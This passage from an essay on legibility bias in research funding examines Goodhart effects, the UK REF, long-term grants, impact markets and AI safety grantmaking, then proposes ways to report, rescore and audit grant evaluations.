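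In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest scores also tends to favour large positive errors. Suppose each score is the true value plus a random error, and the two vary equally. Grants that score 10 points above the mean will then have true values averaging only 5 points above it. These grants are still better than average overall, so a funder can sensibly use such a score as long as it expects them to be worth less than their scores. Legibility bias is worse than random error because it favours the same kinds of work every time.

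Extremal Goodhart arises when the relationship between a measure and its goal holds over the usual range but breaks down beyond it. A policy group with three clauses in recent laws may well be more influential than a group with one, but a group with 50 may be supplying standard wording that nobody disputes.

In causal Goodhart, the evaluator's own intervention breaks the correlation between the measure and the goal. A funder might notice that its most influential grantees receive many citations, and pay to publicise everyone's papers. Citations would rise without the influence that used to produce them.

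Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a documented example from 1989, when a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. The researcher with 10 units of effort is a milder case, since all of her work is real and she deceives nobody.

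Funders who select projects by score can cause regressional and extremal Goodhart effects even if every applicant ignores the scores. When applicants adapt to the scores, the effect is mostly adversarial, though that is a harsh word for people who choose a project because they need the income.

How far a funder pushes also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, with harm more likely when such gaps are common. In the effort example, more traceable work raises both value and score up to 3.1 units, so a researcher who started with none would benefit from some pressure. Beyond that point,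 the same pressure reduces value.

### Paying universities for impact

The UK has rewarded universities for the traceable effects of their research since 2014. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses universities every six or seven years and, according to EdCentral, guides the distribution of about £2 billion a year. Part of the assessment covers impact outside academia. According to UKRI (2023), the country's main public research funder, universities describe this impact in case studies of about five pages, which expert panels grade. UKRI counted 6,975 case studies submitted in 2014.

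A case study has to connect an effect to particular research. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* gives the rules for 2014, when the effect had to have occurred between 2008 and 2013 but the research could be more than a decade older. A department needed one case study for every ten staff it submitted, plus one, so a department with 34 staff needed four. Impact counted for 20% of the overall result, and a fifth of that depended on a separate statement of the department's impact strategy, so each of the four case studies was worth 4% of the overall result. Departments therefore had a strong reason to find a few pieces of research with easily traced effects, and little reason to record effects that nobody could turn into a case study.

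The reward seems to have changed universities' priorities. RAND's *REF 2014 Impact Submissions* (2015), an evaluation of the submission process, found evidence that universities were focusing more on their contribution to society. If academics had given this too little attention before, the change may well have been an improvement, like moving from zero to 3.1 units in the effort example.

Researchers report mixed effects. Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers*, surveyed 3,080 researchers shortly before the 2021 assessment. Most thought the REF had increased the amount of research and made it more relevant to the public. Most also thought it had encouraged game playing, such as embellishing impact, and had reduced novelty and the pursuit of researchers' own intellectual interests. But most said the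 REF had not influenced their own research.

The two answers can't both be right for most people. Researchers may be repeating common complaints about the system, or they may not notice (or not want to admit) how it has affected them. Hiring could also explain some of the gap, because it can change a field even if everyone already in it keeps doing the same work. Times Higher Education reported that in an earlier pilot survey at four universities, 15% of academics said they had had to change the focus of their research. James Wilsdon, who helped write the pilot study, suspected that the pressure was mostly to publish in more prestigious journals and less to change topics.

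Publication records provide stronger evidence of adaptation, though they concern the part of the REF that grades papers, not the part that grades impact. *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, by Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, examined 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. Papers published just before an assessment deadline received substantially fewer citations and appeared in less prominent journals, and both trends reversed abruptly after the deadline. An earlier version of the study found that publications rose by 35% before a deadline and citations fell by 12%, as reported in Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018).

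Selection can't easily explain a pattern that reverses within months. According to Queen Mary University of London, the same researchers also published more steadily in years they spent outside the UK. Some of the pattern may be harmless timing, if people just publish their weaker papers before a deadline. Moqi Groen-Xu, the study's lead researcher, worries more about projects that take longer than an assessment cycle. She argues that researchers with too little time may stick to "low-hanging fruit" in established areas, while those with too much may slack off or hold on to failed projects.

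*Research Excellence Framework significantly increases UK university output but not efficiency* (2023) summarises a study by Albert Banal-Estañol and colleagues, which found that the REF raised UK universities' output without making them more efficient. This result would be expected if the rewards mainly led universities to put more effort and money into whatever the assessment counted.

Many of the case studies still claimed diffuse effects. In politics and international studies, only 13% of those from 2014 directly claimed to have changed a policy, while 96% claimed to have influenced how users of the research understood something. Across all subjects, around half of the case studies featured public engagement, despite fears that panels would rate it poorly, according to the NCCPE, a centre that promotes such work. Expert readers and a flexible form evidently allow claims that a count of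 laws would miss. But Times Higher Education's *The impact of impact* reports a complaint from the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop that engagement only really counted if academics could point to research that had changed people's behaviour. Academics could claim diffuse effects only where they could produce some evidence linking those effects to their research.

The next assessment, REF 2029, will keep impact at 25% of the total, the weight it reached in 2021. The University of Warwick's *Impact Assessment in the Research Excellence Framework* notes that panels will judge impact from case studies alone. However, REF 2029 has dropped the rule that the underlying research must meet a minimum quality grade, and has renamed the impact section "Engagement and Impact".

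### Longer grants and tolerance for failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results when the grant ended. The project worked. The reviewers of his next application wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

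Capecchi is a memorable exception, and we rarely hear about scientists who ignored the same advice and failed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) examined the general effect of such incentives by comparing two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant supports a defined project, typically for three years, and reviewers are unforgiving if it fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, supports people for about five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and it asks to see only five papers. Researchers it drops receive two more years of support while they look for other funding.

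Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH grants. Howard Hughes chooses people who are already doing well, so the team gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators, excluded 49 scientists who had no good match, and compared how each person's output changed after the appointment.

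By their preferred estimate, the appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their topics changed more than those of the comparison group, and other scientists cited their work in a wider range of journals. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the investigators took greater risks, and it would be harder to explain if Howard Hughes had simply picked the most talented people.

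The investigators' output didn't exceed the other group's until four or five years after their appointment, so a funder who scored both groups after three years would have seen no advantage. NIH reviewers also gave the investigators' grant applications worse scores, averaging 178 against 162 on a scale where lower is better. The reviewers may have undervalued adventurous research, but the investigators may also have put less care into their applications because they already had generous funding.

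The study doesn't isolate the effect of patience. Howard Hughes investigators also had more money and better feedback, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. The committees may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new, so the results may reflect whom they selected rather than how scientists adapted to the funding. Howard Hughes also scored its scientists, dropping 15.5% at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, when past achievements mattered much more. The study therefore compares early, strict scoring with later, more lenient scoring. Because it measures success by citations, it provides evidence about slow and risky research but not about mentoring or norms.

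### Prizes for work already done

Retroactive funding ties money directly to scores, because the funder pays only after judging what a project achieved. In an impact market, people who need money at the start can sell investors a share of any future prize, known as an impact certificate. This gives investors a reason to predict what the judges will value. The blockchain network Optimism has spent far more on retroactive rewards than the small impact market Scott Alexander ran for Astral Codex Ten, but Alexander's market is more informative here because its judges explained their scores.

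That trial covered 18 projects related to forecasting. Excluding one unusual project, investors put in about $26,000, and the judges valued the results at roughly $21,000 to $31,000. Investors as a group therefore came close to breaking even, not counting their time.

Austin, one of the judges, wrote in *Austin's Scores* that much of the job was checking whether people had delivered what they promised, though he had expected to weigh hard questions, such as how a blog post compares with a software tool. His dollar figures also tended towards what a project had cost, and he could imagine someone persuading him to double or halve any of them. Three projects accounted for almost all of the value he found, and he had initially dismissed two of the three.

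Austin's notes also show how a retrospective score can influence what future applicants work on. He concluded that forecasting needed fewer essays and papers and more things that many people use, and he wanted to tell applicants in advance what he would pay for. He may have been right about forecasting, but an applicant who read this would have good reason to build a tool instead of writing an essay, even one that might have changed how a few important people thought. He allowed that essays could be good if they attracted plenty of readers and discussion, but this also favours effects that a judge can see.

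The judges gave some credit to diffuse work. Alexander gave a high value to a class that had kept about sixty people for a year, because he had expected most of them to drift away. He had to score it before knowing whether any of them would do something important, so he used attendance plus a guess about later results. Another judge valued a half-built website at $50,000 because it had a small chance of being worth over $1 million, a figure that Austin thought far too high. Judges who allow for future effects can reward slow work, but their scores then depend more on their own guesses.

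A second market in 2024 was open to projects that had applied to Alexander's grants programme but had not received a direct grant. *Invest in ACX Grants projects!* explains that four funders had expressed interest in awarding prizes after about a year. A commenter objected that one applicant wanted to study for a research degree and another wanted to distribute books, and that after a year the funders would know little more about the effects of either. The commenter added that they might know little more about the effects of the books even after twenty years. An organiser replied that the funders would at least know whether the student had won a place or the books had gone out. He added that impact markets work best for projects about which funders can learn a lot in a year, and that investors would have an incentive to find such projects.

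That reply is nearly a concession. If investors earn returns only on what judges can learn within a year, they will prefer projects whose results appear within a year, whatever they think of the others. Judging projects later would reduce the problem, but investors would want compensation for tying up their money longer. So far, there has been too little money and too few rounds to show that these markets changed anyone's plans.

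### What is known about AI safety

There is very little direct evidence from AI safety. A critic of Open Philanthropy's technical grants argued on a forum that the funder favoured empirical research, which academics can produce and a grantmaker can assess fairly easily, over the theory needed to align much more capable systems. The critic said that many promising people who would rather do theory were doing work they didn't believe in because that was where the jobs were, and that they had met two people who had partly burned out as a result.

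This account describes people adapting their work to funding, as the multitask model would predict. But it is second-hand, it comes from someone who strongly believes that theory is more important, and it doesn't establish that legibility was the reason. Open Philanthropy might have funded empirical research because its staff thought it more useful, and people in every field take jobs other than the ones they wanted. Showing that legibility caused the shift would require evidence that the funder valued the two kinds of work equally and still chose the one it could assess more easily.

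In 2026, a former director at Google's philanthropic arm, who helped to give away about $700 million in ten years, published a broader hypothesis that funders in a hurry support what they can check quickly. He argues that this disadvantages organisations close to a problem, such as those run by people who have lived through it. Their leaders often lack the credentials and connections that a distant funder recognises, so assessing them takes longer even when their work is equally good. He recalls that colleagues asked him to get a senior vice president to sign a $2 million grant to a Black-led group working against gun violence, although his organisation's rules did not require an executive's approval for a grant that small.

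He uses "legibility" to mean how easily a funder can assess an organisation, which differs from how easily an evaluator can trace an effect. The two probably overlap, since a list of traceable successes makes an organisation quicker to assess. But his mechanism would work even if every score were accurate. Suppose a grantmaker has 40 hours a week, and two kinds of organisation offer equally good grants of the same size. If one kind takes 10 hours to assess and the other takes 40, she can make four grants a week of the first kind or one of the second. More money would go to the first kind even if nobody underrated the second. At first this changes which organisations get funded, but those that keep losing out may adapt by hiring people who know how to write for funders.

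The hypothesis matters for AI safety because grantmakers in the field already have little time and much more money may soon arrive. But its author's only evidence is his own experience, mostly in other fields, and he now runs organisations that funders find hard to assess. He is confident that speed and legibility shape what philanthropists fund, but only moderately confident that this puts organisations close to the problem at a disadvantage relative to the good they would do. He has no test of the claim yet. He says it would count against the claim if fast funders showed no such skew once researchers accounted for cost-effectiveness, or if the organisations he has in mind did worse than others with the same funding.

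## Whether traceable work deserves extra weight

A funder can reasonably prefer work with traceable effects even if she believes that diffuse work does just as much good on average, because checking results lets her stop paying for projects that fail. Some people in AI safety think funders should press much harder for results they can check. Others think this pressure drives out the best work, or even that research on the most easily understood safety problems makes a catastrophe more likely.

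### What a funder gains by checking

Suppose a funder can choose between projects with traceable effects and projects with diffuse effects. In each group, half the projects produce 2 units of value a year and the other half produce nothing. If the effects are traceable, she learns after a year whether a project works. She keeps it if it does and otherwise replaces it with a new one of the same kind. The expected value is 1 unit in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and the total over five years is about 8.1. If the effects are diffuse, she learns nothing and has no reason to replace anything, so the expected total is 5. Diffuse projects would have to do about 60% more good on average to match traceable ones.

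This advantage is real even if every score is fair. But it depends on the funder acting on what she learns, and on traceable impact being a good guide to value. Suppose she keeps funding the policy groups whose wording ends up in laws. If the legislatures would have written much the same thing anyway, she will spend five years selecting groups that are good at predicting legislation rather than influencing it.

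Strong evidence also deserves more weight than weak evidence. Let m be the average value of similar projects, e the value that the evidence suggests for this one, and r the reliability of that evidence, from 0 for worthless to 1 for perfect. A reasonable best guess is then

m + r(e − m).

With an average of 1 unit, the best guesses are as follows.

| Value suggested by the evidence | Best guess with strong evidence (r = 0.8) | Best guess with weak evidence (r = 0.2) |
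|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The funder should give more weight to a well-documented result than to a poorly documented one, whether it was a success or a failure. Legibility bias arises when she applies this rule only to successes. If she doubts one mentoring programme's unverified success stories, she should be equally slow to conclude that another failed because it has no stories.

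Traceable results also help funders spot empty claims. Organisations with great but diffuse influence and organisations with none can both tell a donor that their work takes years and leaves no trail. If both are equally likely to say this, the donor learns nothing from it, and an organisation that achieves nothing can keep saying it for as long as donors accept it. A funder who never asks for results may also attract people whose projects would fail a check elsewhere. That would lower the average value of diffuse work, and with it the m that a fair-minded funder should fall back on. Whether this has happened in AI safety is unknown.

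### Is illegibility the donor's own fault?

In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that "illegibility is a choice donors make". He says donors model what a grant might achieve, send the money and never ask for the information that would show whether the model was right. By the time they wonder whether it was, negotiating targets with the grantee is harder and sometimes unfair.

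One of Lewars's clients received a report from a project that presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that only four (20%) had been even partially implemented. Lewars doesn't claim that four is a bad result, but he objects that the donor hadn't asked for the number and the grantee hadn't offered it. He also thinks donors inspired by effective altruism have their priorities backwards, because they closely monitor mosquito nets, for which the evidence is already good, and often don't monitor advocacy at all.

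Organisations have often told him that nobody could track their work, and he says this has been false every time. The organisations behind the best projects he has assessed could trace language in an enacted law to their own publications. He wants donors to reward such organisations with more money, which amounts to giving traceable work extra weight.

His argument is strongest for what he calls monitoring, or checking whether an organisation did what it planned. He concedes that evaluation, the wider assessment of what the work achieved, is extremely difficult for policy, where randomised trials are usually impossible. Groups that publicly claim credit can damage the relationships they depend on. People also disagree about whether slowing down AI would be good, which monitoring cannot settle. His proposal to agree on targets and their probabilities before the grant is a remedy for poor monitoring.

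Asking in time would therefore remove some illegibility, but probably not the kind that most affects diffuse work. A donor who asks early enough can learn how many recommendations a government adopted, but not which article changed an official's mind if the official doesn't know, as many of the officials Carol Weiss interviewed didn't. Lewars may well be right that every organisation he met had something it could track, but that doesn't show that the trackable part contained most of the value. Almost every target in his sample plan, which comes from a climate advocacy group, is the passage of a bill or the survival of a government programme.

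Reporting also takes time. Lewars had suggested half a day, but someone with experience inside an organisation replied that reporting to just one funder usually takes longer, and that several funders may each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars answered that a grantee can report in minutes whether a bill passed, and that funders should agree on shared indicators. The first answer works best for organisations whose goal is to get bills passed.

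Lewars has a commercial interest in the question. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm with its own monitoring specialist, and he recommends that most donors giving more than $1 million a year hire a consultant or advisory firm with monitoring expertise. His work also gives him access to grant reports that most critics never see, so his examples are useful even if his enthusiasm for monitoring should be treated with some caution.

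He supports his case with a finding from Future Matters, a think tank and consultancy in Berlin. Of 22 major donors who earn to give (take well-paid jobs in order to donate), 13 couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six who worked at frontier AI companies. Future Matters attributes the problem to poor legibility, while Lewars blames donors for not asking.

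The finding fits both explanations and a third, that some of this work achieves nothing. The group was small, and even if it had been a random sample of such donors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. Lewars treats the company employees as a telling case because they are closest to the technology, but an engineer at an AI company may know no more than anyone else about what happens in a congressional office. The finding also concerns what donors know, and a donor who can't tell whether work achieves anything may still fund it. Future Matters works on AI safety itself and raises donations, so it has some interest in how donors see the field.

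### What demands for legibility may cost

By contrast, in a 2019 discussion of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the fund's managers agreed that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, should be more legible, but worried about what happens to organisations that go too far. His main example was American public education. He thought standardised curricula and tests had greatly reduced the variation between schools in a system where most of the value comes from the exceptional cases.

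A small change to an earlier example shows how large this loss could be. Suppose one project in a hundred is worth 500 units and the rest are worth 1 each, so the average is about 6. A funder then demands clear results from everyone. This cuts some waste, raising the value of ordinary projects to 1.2 units, but it halves the chance of a 500-unit success because some of the strangest projects can't meet the demand. The average falls by 38%, to about 3.7. An evaluator who reviewed 23 of the new projects would have an 89% chance of seeing no 500-unit project. She would probably report, correctly, that the policy had raised the value of a typical grant by a fifth.

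A critic in the discussion accepted that chasing measurable results had harmed schools, including at the top end, but rejected the comparison with the Center. Public schools also have to serve ordinary pupils well, so exceptional outcomes are a poor way to judge them. The Center had a narrower audience and funders who largely shared its goals, which made distortion less likely. It could also become more legible without anything like a standardised test, by explaining what it taught and why, publishing attendance figures without trying to maximise them, and keeping a list of lessons learned.

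The manager replied that the Center had already done at least this much by describing its classes and publishing the number of workshops and its total of 1,045 alumni. He didn't think this was enough either. So the two agreed that the Center should become more legible and disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be to go further.

The critic's distinction between describing work and rewarding it by a number seems right to me, but whether it holds depends on the funders as much as on the organisation.

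Once a donor compares two workshops by attendance, the organisers have a reason to fill seats, whatever they intended by publishing the figure. Neither side offered data on whether demands for traceable impact had prevented exceptional projects. The best related evidence is Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of biologists, which didn't test such demands directly.

### When solving an understandable problem might do harm

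Wei Dai's objection goes further, because it implies that some successful safety work has negative value. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. For example, most companies would not knowingly release a model that helps people build biological weapons. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may release a model before these problems are solved.

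He reasons that leaders will hold back a powerful AI system for as long as they can see an unsolved problem. Researchers who solve a legible problem therefore bring the release closer. That leaves less time to solve the problems leaders can't see, any of which could still cause a catastrophe. Work on highly legible problems could then have low or even negative value, as could work that makes AI more capable. By the same reasoning, making an illegible problem understandable is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

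The legibility of a problem and the traceability of work on it can vary independently, as some invented examples show.

| | Traceable effect | Diffuse effect |
|---|---|---|
| Legible problem | A company adopts a published method for refusing requests about weapons | A course draws students into careers preventing misuse |
| Illegible problem | A company changes a policy and cites a philosopher's paper on an obscure question | Years of essays gradually persuade researchers that the question matters |

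Work on poorly understood problems is often hard to trace. Wei Dai expects problems that leaders don't understand to be obscure to many researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected. A funder who doesn't understand a problem will also struggle to recognise progress on it. Even successful work to make a problem understandable can be hard to trace, because its effect is to change what people think, and once a problem seems obvious, few people remember that someone had to explain it.

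The response to Wei Dai's own post is a small example. He was amazed that nobody could cite an earlier written version of such a simple argument. Some commenters replied that people in AI safety already reasoned this way, and one found the core of the argument in a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris. An evaluator who later asked readers what the post had changed could expect very different answers from different readers.

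### Would leaders really wait?

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely leaders are to hold back. Let h be the probability that they would delay a system because of a given legible problem. If they would, solving the problem brings the release forward and raises the chance of catastrophe by a. If they would release the system anyway, solving the problem makes it safer and lowers the chance by b. The expected change in risk is

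ha − (1 − h)b,

so the work does harm on balance only if h is greater than b ÷ (a + b). If a and b are equal, the threshold is 50%. If b is three times as large as a, it is 75%.

Several commenters thought h was low. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to lead companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause also counts against the premise, since the company had written those commitments for dangers it understood. But one commenter noted that current models aren't that dangerous, so leaders' behaviour today may be a poor guide to what they would do later.

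Wei Dai answered that his argument still works if "legible problems" is replaced by problems that are actually likely to delay a release. This version is more defensible but much narrower. A funder would need to know which problems would cause a particular company to wait, and the argument gives her no reason to avoid funding work on the others.

Wei Dai wrote the post after feeling uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. One commenter gave a poor model spec (a document that sets out how a model should behave) as an example of a problem that is easy to understand but extremely unlikely to slow Anthropic down. The commenter thought that without Carlsmith, the company would build dangerous AI just as soon, but with a worse spec.

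The same commenter objected that Wei Dai had treated legible and illegible problems as equally tractable. Problems often become legible because researchers can demonstrate them in real models, which also makes them easier to solve. So the best time to work on a problem may be shortly before AI becomes dangerously capable, when many people can see it. The commenter conceded that such problems would also be less neglected by then.

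Work on legible problems, such as aligning current models, may also build knowledge and skills that researchers need to align far more capable models. Wei Dai attributes a similar argument to Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Wei Dai would ask in return whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

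A more sympathetic commenter reached a similar conclusion without assuming that companies would delay a release. In his view, progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, and training on human feedback is the main example. If he is right, doubting that companies would delay is not a defense of that kind of work. But the claim has to be argued separately for each method.

Wei Dai's argument also has the weakness that Lewars complains about in advocacy. If a problem is obscure, outsiders can't easily tell who is making progress on it and who is wasting time, as one commenter who works on such problems admitted. Another commenter warned that if legibility correlates with real importance and leaders won't wait, the argument would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". Wei Dai later published a list of the problems he had tried to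 make more legible and said that some had become more legible, perhaps partly because of him.

Wei Dai's argument gives a funder scoring past work a reason to examine which problem the work addressed, but no general reason to discount traceable effects. If a technique removed the last visible obstacle to releasing a dangerous model, its wide adoption might deserve a negative score. But a law that made companies wait would be at least as traceable, and on his reasoning it would be very good.

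### Which way funders lean in AI safety

Jason Green-Lowe argues that political advocacy does badly with AI safety funders. If he is right, they probably don't favour traceable effects above all, since an advocacy group can sometimes point to wording it supplied. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws and closed in 2025 for lack of money. He estimates that three people do research on US AI governance for every one who does advocacy. He thinks the field already has a dozen good policy ideas that nobody is promoting, and that funders prefer research partly because their grantmaking teams have about four people with academic-style backgrounds for every political advocate.

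A former colleague of Green-Lowe's roughly estimated that direct advocacy receives about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million of some $800 million a year. The colleague's 90% confidence interval was wide, from 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish all their grants. These figures can't establish a bias by themselves, because nobody knows the right share. Both Green-Lowe and his colleague worked for an organisation that would have benefited if advocacy had received a larger share.

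The Center could show traceable results. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and in three cases an office accepted the Center's proposed changes to a draft bill. One set of changes gave a safety office more power. But a sympathetic reader who tried to verify the Center's achievements independently found it hard to do so, and the colleague wrote that the Center didn't really know what impact it had had. Much of its work was building relationships that might have mattered later.

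The two former colleagues explain the lack of funding in nearly opposite ways. Green-Lowe blames a lack of measurement. He says funders use no formal criteria for most governance grants and follow their intuitions, which lead them to favour research whose route to reducing risk nobody has explained. His former colleague thinks funders favour organisations with immediate, concrete outputs, which puts ambitious advocacy at a disadvantage.

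Both could be partly right, because the output of research is much easier to see than its effect. A grantmaker who used to be a researcher can judge a paper's quality in an afternoon, even if she has no idea whether it will influence a law. She can't judge a meeting with a congressional aide in the same way, so research is more legible to her, although its effects on policy may be more diffuse than those of lobbying. A former congressional aide might find the meeting easier to judge. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on who gives out the money.

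### One donor's test

Green-Lowe reports that at least one major donor tried to measure the counterfactual impact of advocacy. The donor estimated how much good a group's proposed laws would do if they passed, then asked how close the laws had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't understand why this counted against the Center, whose proposals were less likely to pass than most but would have done much more good.

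The donor's test, as he describes it, multiplies a bill's value by how close it came to passing. But a group's counterfactual impact depends on how much it changed the bill's chances, which can differ greatly from how close the bill came. Suppose one group works on a modest bill worth 1 unit and raises its chance of passing from 50% to 52%. Another works on a bill worth 100 units and raises its chance from zero to 0.1%. The test gives the modest bill 1 × 0.52 = 0.52 and the ambitious one 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The groups' actual contributions are 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 and 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the test ranks them in the wrong order.

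Nobody can distinguish a 0.1% chance of success from zero, so any group with a hopeless bill could use the ambitious group's defence that a small chance justified the cost. A funder that distrusts such claims will sometimes reject an excellent long shot, but if it accepted them all, it would mostly fund failures. The test may also have been more careful than Green-Lowe's second-hand account suggests.

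### How the funders answered

Open Philanthropy told the Center that its counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations of its legal type. It praised the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and found its lobbying record better than expected but still too weak. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that the Center was doing good work but that Longview's donors had more promising opportunities than they could fund. Neither organisation gave scores or benchmarks, so Green-Lowe couldn't tell what result would have been good enough.

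Green-Lowe overstates the case if he means that funders had no criteria at all. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of considerations for governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, and says it weighs them holistically. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a single score from −5 to +5 and funded those above a threshold. Green-Lowe wanted a separate score for each criterion, as in the homelessness grants he had helped to administer for five years, where a programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised.

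One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite abuse, since a group scored on its meetings could arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could keep adding factors until the total was a reasonable guide. He argued that a restaurant isn't cheating when it washes its dishes to pass an inspection, because clean dishes make food safer. That works when the items on the checklist are closely tied to the goal. Advocacy has few such items, and the measures he suggests, such as meetings, media mentions and edits to bills, would mostly reward effects that can be traced.

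Another grantmaker proposed comparing projects by "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later concluded that these estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe still wants grantmakers to attempt the estimates. He argues that if they can't estimate a project's value to the nearest factor of ten, they don't know enough to choose between individual projects and should fund the most promising category, which he believes is advocacy. But an evaluator who can't compare two projects will usually find it no easier to compare two categories.

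Funders also had reasons unrelated to legibility to reject the Center. According to the former colleague, it hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs, and two founding members left early. Advocacy can also backfire by making AI safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. In the United States, donations to lobbying organisations like the Center aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't make them. *We need unhobbled donors* describes a related limit in election campaigns, where influence depends largely on the number of donors, so a few rich donors can't make up for a shortage of others by giving more.

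Other donors judged the Center more favourably. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, supported it more than once. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, an independent donor who had reviewed many organisations listed it among his top five candidates. The rejections therefore reflected particular funders' judgements as well as the Center's record, and we can't tell from this case whether legibility influenced those judgements.

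The case for favoring traceable work may weaken as more money arrives. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* predicts that almost any project with a clear case will be able to find funding, while important projects that are hard to reason about will lack attention. This is a forecast, and a project can have a clear case without having traceable effects. But if most projects with good evidence already have as much money as they can use, giving them more will achieve little. A donor could then accept every argument for checking results and still do more good by funding work whose effects are harder to trace.

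## How funders can correct their scores and their use of them

A funder who suspects legibility bias can try to make her scores more accurate or rely on them less. She will probably need to do some of both. Accurate scores can become inaccurate once funding depends on them and people start trying to raise them, but a bad score does little harm if she hardly uses it.

### Reporting what the evaluator could see

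The easiest improvement is to publish, beside each score, how many grants and how much of the money the evaluator could grade, how long she spent, whom she contacted and which years she examined. Sempere's review could have included a line such as "17 of 23 grants and 64% of the money graded, mostly from web searches". Anyone who quoted his success rate of 30 to 40% would have seen how limited his evidence was.

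Funders should also give ungraded grants a label other than "failed", preferably one that says why there is no grade. The evaluator may not have looked for evidence of impact, may have found none, or may have looked too early. If nobody has looked, somebody should. If it was too early, the funder only needs to schedule a later review.

Both measures prevent missing information from being scored as zero, and they take a few minutes per grant. But if "unknown" carries no penalty, a grantee with bad news benefits from not reporting it. The funder can limit this by scheduling a few short questions in the grant agreement, accepting confidential answers, and treating a refusal to answer as some evidence of failure. Sempere's follow-up supports the separate label, since he found real work in some cases where information had been missing. Nobody seems to have tested whether donors notice a coverage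 line or just remember the headline number.

### Scoring the same grant again

Scoring a grant a second or third time, years later, can reveal effects that were not yet visible at the first scoring. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the funder's first grant to the programme that became MATS, which was $250,000 in 2019. The programme was then some students' side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. An evaluator scoring the grant after twelve months would have had little reason to predict this growth.

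Berger chose the example with hindsight, and other small programmes from those years presumably stayed small or closed. Manifund is a platform that lets selected individuals, called regrantors, give away a budget. Its *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* makes the bolder argument that a few successes like Timaeus can prove the value of the whole programme. Four people gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organisation, in August 2023. It later merged with another organisation and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

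In principle, one huge success can make up for many failures. But the $160 million is money another funder has committed, so it reflects that funder's expectations and not yet any reduction in risk. Manifund would also have to show that Timaeus would have struggled to find $143,000 elsewhere.

Scores can also fall with time. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt advise funders to use the longest practical time horizon, partly because victories can be reversed. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous but was gradually undone, while airline deregulation survived strong early opposition.

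The main work of rescoring is maintaining records and contacts, and each passing year adds rival explanations for the outcome. A funder can also cheat by rescoring at a flattering moment, so she should fix the dates in advance and leave the old scores visible. Sometimes a scheduled event can serve as the date. Astral Codex Ten's update on the Seattle voting grant mentions the general elections of November 2027, when unusually close results might show that the new system had put stronger pairs of candidates on the ballot. But a funder who expects AI to transform the world within a few years can't wait for a ten-year score before deciding what to support.

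### Auditing a random sample

Rescoring grants doesn't help if the evaluator repeats the same weak search for evidence of impact. To find out what that search misses, a funder can thoroughly investigate a random sample of apparent failures. Suppose, for illustration, that she has made 100 grants, half for policy and technical work and half for ideas and talent.

| | Policy and technical | Ideas and talent |
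|---|---|---|
| Grants | 50 | 50 |
| Desk review finds an effect | 20 | 8 |
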